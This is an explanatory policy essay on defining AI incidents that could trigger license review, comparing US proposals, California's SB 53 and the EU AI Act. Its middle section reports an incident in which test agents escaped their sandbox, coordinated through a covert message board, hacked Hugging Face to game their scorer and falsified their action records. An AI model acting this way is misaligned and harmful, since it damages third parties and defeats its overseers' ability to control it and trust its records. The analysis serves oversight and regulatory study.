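# Defining serious AI incidents that trigger license review

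## What is a license review, and why would an incident start one?

A license is the state's permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Nuclear plants, banks, airlines and doctors all need one. The applicant shows that it meets certain requirements, the regulator attaches conditions, and the activity may begin. Members of the US Congress have proposed a similar arrangement for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws and bills usually identify these companies by the amount of computation used in training, and sometimes by revenue. The threshold in one federal bill is 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

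If such licenses existed, a regulator would eventually have to decide whether something that went wrong at a developer justified a license review, which is a formal re-examination of a license already granted. A review may end with no change, new conditions, suspension or revocation. Suspension stops the activity temporarily, usually until the company has fixed a stated problem. Revocation ends the permission, and a company that wants to resume must apply again. A regulator facing immediate danger may suspend a license first and review it afterwards.

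US law already has general rules for suspending or revoking a license. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies act, counts permits, certificates, approvals and registrations as licenses. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke one, it must normally tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct might justify doing so, and give the holder a chance to comply. The exceptions are willful violations and cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

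### Why write the trigger down?

A regulator grants a license based on what it knows at the time. For a frontier developer, that knowledge goes out of date quickly, because the company may release several new models in a year and change how it uses them internally even more often. Incidents are some of the best evidence of how the safeguards work in practice. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). If the makers of those models had held licenses, a regulator would have had to decide whether all, some or none of the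 nineteen events called for a review.

Without a stated trigger, a regulator would decide case by case whether to open a license review, under whatever political pressure there was at the time. Developers would not know which events put their licenses at risk, so the cautious course would be to report as little as the law allows. A fixed list goes out of date, and AI systems fail in ways that nobody listed, so the regulator could keep the power to open a review for other reasons, provided it states them. That would make reviews somewhat less predictable, but probably still more predictable than having no list at all.

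### Reporting, review and sanction

Three tests are easy to confuse once an incident becomes public. The reporting threshold determines whether a developer must tell the authorities about an event. The review trigger determines whether the event starts a license review. The sanction threshold determines whether the regulator may punish the developer, for example with a fine.

The threshold for reporting an event can be low, because a report takes fairly little work and the regulator cannot judge an event it doesn't know about. A license review takes much more time from both the regulator and the developer, and it unsettles the developer's customers and investors, so the event should give some reason to doubt the grounds for the license. A sanction normally requires proof that the developer broke a rule or a license condition.

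In a hypothetical case, a licensed developer is testing an AI agent on hacking exercises when a wrong network setting lets the agent reach a stranger's server. The agent opens a few files before the monitoring system stops the run eight minutes later. The developer informs the server's owner and the regulator the next day. If the law requires a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, this event clearly qualifies. But if the regulator granted the license partly because the developer had shown that its monitoring would stop an escape within ten minutes, the event if anything supports the license. The regulator might only ask about the network setting, and if no license condition covered that setting, there would be nothing to sanction either.

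Whether an incident calls for a report, a review or a sanction depends on more than how much harm it did. If this were the fourth escape in two months from the same cause, the regulator would have good reason to open a review, even though no single escape did much damage. If the developer had hidden the escape, it would deserve a penalty for failing to report, however harmless the event was. It might well face a review too, because licensing depends on the regulator being able to believe what the developer tells it. A grave accident could justify a review that ends without any sanction, because the developer may have met every licence condition and the conditions may have been too weak.

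Some official documents deliberately separate reporting from punishment, including two that Schwab and colleagues found in India. National guidelines there describe an AI incident database in which reports carry no threat of penalty, and a report on AI in finance recommends "a tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage disclosure. Licensing complicates this because a review may feel like a penalty to the company, whatever the law calls it. If every report started a review, the tolerant approach would lose much of its benefit.

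### Where licensing stands in December 2026

In September 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law under which an independent oversight body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To be licensed, a company would have to maintain risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and a program for reporting adverse incidents. The framework did not specify which incidents would put a license in question.

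Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and provide information on request, and they could not deploy a system if they did not comply. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. Although the bill is not called a licensing bill, it would make deployment depend on cooperating with the tests, which is a weaker requirement than passing them. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

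That same month, in talks led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a separate group of senators was negotiating a draft that would let the federal government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The company could challenge that decision in federal court. Developers of the most capable models would also have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and a lobbyist. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how far the blocking power should go. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof of reasonable precautions.

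On those terms the draft is not quite licensing, because a power to block a release applies at one moment and leaves the regulator no continuing license to reopen. That power would also do little about a model that a company uses only internally. The talks had stalled by the end of September, and Cruz said any committee vote on the bill would have to wait for the session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

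The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16. They cited the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that the developers' recent transparency commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

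*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three House and Senate proposals that were under consideration by early December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3 according to the press release that Targeted News Service carried, comes closest to a license in the full sense. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime": a developer would need approval before it could release an advanced model.
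- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as external deployment. Emergency orders to halt would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.
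- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. Its July version would have made large developers register, as the analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. Registration tells a regulator who is building frontier models, but does not by itself let the regulator refuse anyone.

Congress has enacted none of these. But Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, so something like approval before release may already exist in practice. Such an informal arrangement is a poor model for license review because it does not have to give the developer a defined status that a regulator can reopen under published rules.

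No government appears to license frontier development by statute. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, is the model for much later drafting. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models but doesn't require a license to train one. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen countries that host no frontier developer, and found that none outside the EU even legally requires companies to evaluate the models they build.

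China probably comes nearest to licensing AI. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice companies file before launch, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of the services it has accepted, so filing works much like a permit. The authorities can also order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious. But the duty to file applies only to services offered to the public in China, so a developer can train a model and use it in-house without filing.

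This comparison therefore has to draw on two imperfect kinds of evidence. AI reporting laws define incidents, but there is no AI license for a regulator to review after one. Licensed industries such as nuclear power and finance have long experience of linking events to a regulator's powers, but their technologies behave quite differently from AI.

### What counts as an incident?

Many AI policies borrow their vocabulary from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, reproduce its 2024 definition of an AI incident, and Schwab and colleagues give the more severe categories. In substance the terms are these:

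- **AI incident:** an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment.
- **Serious AI incident:** an incident in which that harm reaches a higher level, namely death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.
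- **AI hazard:** an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or to an "AI disaster", which is one that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

The OECD distinguishes an incident from a hazard by whether harm has happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also counts "near harm" events as incidents. In the invented case above, the eight-minute escape would be a hazard under the OECD terms, or an incident if opening the files broke a privacy law that protects fundamental rights.

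The OECD terms sort events by their consequences, but a regulator deciding whether to review a license mainly needs to know what an event reveals about the developer's safeguards. For example, a fraudster might use a model to cause serious harm in a way that the regulator had foreseen and accepted when it granted the license. Another event might be a hazard that harmed no one but showed that the developer cannot shut down its own system. The hazard seems a better reason for a review, although the OECD terms rank it lower.

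Few governments have turned even the basic definition into a working duty to report. Schwab and colleagues used the OECD's definition of a serious incident to search for such duties concerning general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. They recorded 27 operative provisions and 78 confirmed absences, where a completed search found no rule. These are counts of database records, not jurisdictions. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had no duty of any kind, and France and Germany had only the duties set by EU law. Of the four areas of governance surveyed, serious-incident reporting was the one where the absence of a rule was the most common result.

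The 27 provisions also include recommendations and an unenacted Brazilian bill, so not all of them are binding. Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs an addressee, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen of the provisions state no consequence, and only three state both a consequence and a deadline. Among the twenty jurisdictions surveyed, only the EU has a binding duty in force for providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report certain incidents, but the survey does not cover it. A separate assessment, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), found that fewer than 30% of 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

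Finance is a partial exception. The financial-sector documents in the twenty-jurisdiction survey are all soft law, yet Schwab and colleagues classed 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable. They attribute this to the relationship between supervisor and firm. The firms are already on the supervisor's register and in regular contact with it, and a firm that ignores the guidance can expect the supervisor to raise the matter at their next meeting.

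## What must be reported in California, and why did the Hugging Face breach fall outside it?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It does not create a licensing system, but two other states use the same incident definition, and a serious incident tested that definition within seven months.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The Act obliges frontier developers to report what it calls critical safety incidents. Its threshold is more than 10²⁶ training operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and it covers a company as soon as such a training run begins. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of incident. In substance they are these:

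- Compromised weights. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. (Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone who holds them can run the model.)
- Catastrophic harm. A catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, materializes and does harm.
- Loss of control. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
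- Deception of the developer. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of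 its developer or user.

Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied the complete weights of a frontier model, the developer would have no duty to report it until someone was hurt. The Act's whistleblower chapter defines the same term slightly more broadly, to include compromised weights that lead to property damage, but that definition only helps to determine which employees the chapter protects.

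### Deadlines, contents and penalties

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If a model escaped but had not yet hurt or deceived anyone, neither deadline would apply, however dangerous the escape looked.

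The developer's report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the event was associated with internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also file reports, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

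The reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the office or the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information, so outsiders may learn roughly how many incidents there were, but not whose they were.

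Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. An earlier draft would have made such assessments public. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

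Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only large frontier developers are liable for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section does not cover them. A large developer can also be penalized for breaking its own published safety framework or making a materially false statement about it, so an event that nobody had to report could still lead to a penalty. A report cannot lead to a license review under the Act, because the Office of Emergency Services has no power to halt a model, order a change or question the developer's right to continue.

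Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California does. An incident that falls outside the definition in California should therefore fall outside it in all three states. New York requires the report within 72 hours instead of 15 days, which gets information to the state sooner but doesn't change which incidents must be reported.

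### The July 2026 breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

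OpenAI published its fullest account on August 26, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report. Both trace the problem to training runs in May, when agents that could not get a file they needed began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. By May 26 some agents had used the same service to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

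On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. On July 4, the agents' traffic took the service down. OpenAI then revoked credentials, fixed the flaw it had found and rebuilt the service. The managers of that response either did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

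Within a day the agents had built a new message board and found another way onto the internet. They looked for material about their test, and some guessed that Hugging Face might hold it. On July 10 an agent found 14 publicly exposed sets of Hugging Face user credentials. On July 11 agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of the production processes that handle datasets, taken full control of at least one machine, collected production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

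Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes more than 17,000 recorded events and an attacker that appeared to be an autonomous agent system. The company closed the flaws, notified law enforcement and said it did not know which model was behind the attack. On July 19, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's internal network. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and the two companies concluded that they were probably dealing with the same incident. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

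OpenAI also invited outside investigators: two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

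Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they had already worked out how to produce the right answer by cheating. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject an answer found that way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were found, so the agents could have submitted theirs days earlier and passed.

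OpenAI (2026), by contrast, described models breaking in to obtain the test's solutions in its first disclosure. Counting from July 20, a report to California would have been due by August 4. The report would probably have repeated that early explanation, and OpenAI would have had no duty to correct it.

The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, worked within agreed limits. OpenAI restricted their review to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the first signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. They agreed not to examine how effective the safeguards were, how far the security compromise went, or how well OpenAI had investigated and planned its repairs. They also didn't examine whether the episode was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what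 they mark in the text. Their report explains well what the agents did and why. A regulator reviewing a license would need to know at least as much about the company, including why nobody stopped the run on June 27 and whether the repairs would hold.

According to OpenAI, the company already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble and used them on many training runs, but did not run them on this evaluation. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

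### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The breach killed or injured no one, caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and did not involve the theft of OpenAI's weights. Deception of the developer is therefore the only kind of critical safety incident that could apply. In July, before the detailed accounts appeared, Arnold and Llerena examined each element of that category and found each uncertain. The August evidence changes that assessment somewhat.

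In July, it was hard to tell whether the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. Wijk and colleagues later found that they had. At least a fifth of the agents in the dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% falsified parts of it by making the record show one command while a different one ran. The cases the investigators found were small trials of the technique, and the agents' stated reason was to fool the automated scorer.

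A scorer is not obviously part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", since it grades the agents' work and doesn't restrain them. But a developer would also use the record the agents were falsifying to find out what they had done. The agents also reasoned often about getting past automated security checks, including some of OpenAI's own, but very rarely about hiding from people. The Act does not require that a human be deceived, so this element now seems more likely met than not. This evidence calls for some caution because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have given too charitable an account.

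The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI much, because it exempts deception only within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably does not apply for the same reason, and add that the test was not, to their knowledge, meant to involve an attack on a real company. Some press coverage treated the exception as decisive. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower. OpenAI could reply that a test which rewards breaking through security, with the filters off, is bound to elicit some deception. But that would stretch "designed to elicit" to cover almost anything a test provokes.

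The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider the link between the deception and such risk too remote. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and an intrusion that does little financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

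The breach was arguably reportable, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The breach also need only demonstrate an increased risk, not cause a catastrophe. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models' capabilities now "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", so it would have some trouble arguing that the event showed no increase in risk. Yet OpenAI also reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This suggests that the danger lay largely in how the company ran its tests, although the Act covers risks from development and internal use as well as from public release.

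The wording is a further obstacle because the deception itself must demonstrate the increased risk. The alarming conduct in this breach was the hacking of another company, which was not mainly a deception of OpenAI. The clearest deception was the falsified records, which were small experiments and did not open any of Hugging Face's systems. The hacking and the falsified records each meet part of the definition, but probably neither meets all of it. On balance, the state had a defensible case for treating the breach as outside the law, though this was much less clear by the end of August than it had seemed in July.

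### What the state said

Two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing on August 10. The agenda, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists Anthropic and OpenAI as speakers, followed by the Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told the members that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He spoke sixteen days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings.

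Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, raised a doubt that went beyond this one decision: "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The law's design is weak here because the developer first decides whether an event qualifies, and that judgment depends on facts only it has. If it decides the event does not qualify, it sends nothing, and the state has no report to check.

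The state learned of the breach anyway because Hugging Face and then OpenAI announced it, but the public can't always rely on companies to announce such events. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that incident either, nor the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed.

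### Should the definition be wider?

Asked about the gap, a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. There is a reasonable case for that position. AI companies suffer phishing attacks and leaked passwords as other companies do, and an emergency agency would learn little about catastrophic risk from reports of them. Other laws already deal with hacking, and Hugging Face went to law enforcement without relying on SB 53. A wider reporting duty would also take up staff time at the companies and the agency, and the Legislature's stated aim was to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. While considering the bill in September 2025, the California Assembly's privacy committee described the approach as "very light-touch" and the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

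That predecessor was SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Eight members of Congress from California had urged him to veto it, calling the dangers the bill addressed "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the breach that they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna said regulation belongs at the federal level.

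Wiener's view seems to have hardened over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, but in September he told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047". That bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several listed ways, including a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. Both descriptions fit the breach well, and neither depends on deception. Wiener is probably right, but not certainly, because the developer or the state would still have had to find a demonstrable increase in risk, which is close to the element that causes the most trouble under SB 53.

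Arnold and Llerena also have an argument for widening the law that doesn't depend on SB 1047. They object that SB 53 requires even a simple report only if several contested facts are true, when the purpose of the report is to bring those facts out. The breach supports their objection. The evidence of falsified records came from outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 records of agents' work, mostly with the help of AI. A developer deciding in the first two weeks whether its agents had been deceptive would have had much less evidence.

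Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on how much the government or the public could learn about the risks from an event. Reportable events would include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if they harmed no one, as they would under some federal bills. Arnold and Llerena would also give an agency the power to investigate and to adjust the list over time, and would let developers file a brief notice at first if a full report might interfere with containing the event. They would keep today's narrow categories for duties that are more burdensome to developers.

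This seems the stronger case, at least for a reporting threshold. The spokesperson's point is a good argument against a law covering every cybersecurity incident, but the main proposals are much narrower. A rule for models that escape a developer's containment and enter someone else's systems would cover the Hugging Face breach but not the phishing emails. Arnold and Llerena's own test is vaguer. "Unexpected" behavior occurs in nearly every evaluation of a new model, and without further rules a cautious developer might report all of it.

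The narrow definition would work badly for starting license reviews, as well as for deciding what developers report. If OpenAI had held a license, the strongest reasons to question it would have been that the run continued after the alert of June 27 and that it lacked monitors the company already used elsewhere. Neither fact counts under the SB 53 definition, which concerns what the model did and whom it harmed. A developer could also meet the definition through a deception that its monitors caught within minutes, which would be a better record than OpenAI's.

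### OpenAI's request, and what can change now

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on August 21, 2026 its global affairs team wrote in a LinkedIn post that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, directly connected this reversal to the breach.

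OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor new models during training and evaluation, so that they would notice if a model hacked into a computer system or obtained confidential data. It also wanted tighter cybersecurity rules for the whole development process (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, objected in the same article that the costs would fall hardest on smaller developers and could form a regulatory "moat" around companies like OpenAI, though he allowed that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same point about small companies in a letter to Newsom a year earlier.

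The objection would be weaker if the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, because most start-ups would then have nothing to pay. The proposed monitoring would help a developer find out sooner that its agents had broken into another company, but the developer would still not have to tell the state unless the definition also changed.

The post came ten days before the California constitution's August 31 deadline for passing most bills that year. After the session closed, Newsom had until September 30 to sign them, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The Attorney General has opened an investigation of the breach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, argues that how the state carries out SB 53 affects AI governance across the United States and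 abroad. The shared definition in New York and Illinois is one reason to agree.

Newsom's office answered the critics by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". By January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards, the Act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules that accept an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of the state's, but the Act gives it no power to add a category of incident. Any further change to the definition would require a new bill, and the next Legislature convenes on December 7, 2026.

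## What counts as a serious incident under the EU AI Act, and what can follow?

The EU AI Act covers many of the same companies as SB 53 but defines a reportable incident by its consequences. A single death can be enough, whether or not a model deceived anyone. Frontier developers report to the European Commission's AI Office, which, unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, can investigate and order changes.

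### Four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
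- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list is close to the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, except that the item on fundamental rights lacks the word "serious". As written, it might therefore cover any breach of data protection law. All four items describe something that has already happened, so an escape that the developer catches before it does any damage does not qualify.

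The words "directly or indirectly" cover harm that also depends on a human decision. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who relies on a system's incorrect analysis of a medical image and chooses the wrong treatment, harming the patient. The Commission would count this as indirect harm because it would not have occurred without the system's error. The draft excludes harm that results from unexpected uses or users' own unexpected errors. This exclusion is easier to apply to a system that analyzes scans than to a general-purpose model, which people use for many different purposes.

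### Two duties to report

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

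Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. These providers are the EU's nearest equivalent to frontier developers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

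One event can trigger both reporting duties. If a software company built a hiring tool on a frontier model and the tool systematically rejected women, the software company would report under Article 73, and the model's developer might have to report under Article 55.

The shared definition fits Article 55 awkwardly because it refers to AI systems, which are working products, while Article 55 concerns the models inside them. The draft guidance notes this problem but refers developers to a code of practice and separate Commission guidelines instead of resolving it.

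Article 73 is much more detailed about what happens next. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, 10 days if someone died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Any licensing regime would benefit from copying this rule, because a developer's natural response to an incident is to patch the system at once, which can destroy the evidence that a license review would need.

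The national authority has seven days after being notified of a serious incident to take appropriate measures under EU product safety law. It must inform the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it takes any measures.

### How the draft guidance narrows the definition

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft on September 26 and accepted comments until November 7 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

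For fundamental rights, the draft restores the seriousness requirement that the Act's wording lacks. Providers would have to report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The Commission wants to spare authorities a flow of reports that call for no action. The draft is not entirely consistent, because one of its examples of indirect harm is a credit-scoring system that wrongly flags one person as unreliable, so that a lender refuses a loan. Under the large-scale test, the provider would presumably not have to report that unless the same error affected many applicants.

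The draft applies the word "irreversible" strictly to critical infrastructure. Its examples include losing patient records that cannot be reconstructed and permanently disabling a power substation that would take years to replace. A three-day blackout would probably not qualify under this item, although it might under another if people died. This would be a poor test for triggering license review. If an AI system cut off a city's electricity for a day, a regulator would have good reason to question the developer's safeguards, even if engineers restored power by the next morning.

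The seriousness of property damage depends mainly on whether the owner can still use the property for its intended purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. These criteria work for a machine, but it is hard to say what they would mean for a copied code repository.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in July 2026 that the Commission had not yet published the final guidance. The Commission appears not to have published it by early December either.

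### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 73's duty to report serious incidents took effect on August 2, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists it as in force from that day. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, delayed most of the high-risk rules but not the chapter that contains Article 73. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postpones the main high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

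The duty may apply to almost no one for now. The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful that any company yet legally counts as the provider of a high-risk system. Many existing systems may remain exempt for longer, because under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already on the market before the new dates generally comes under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

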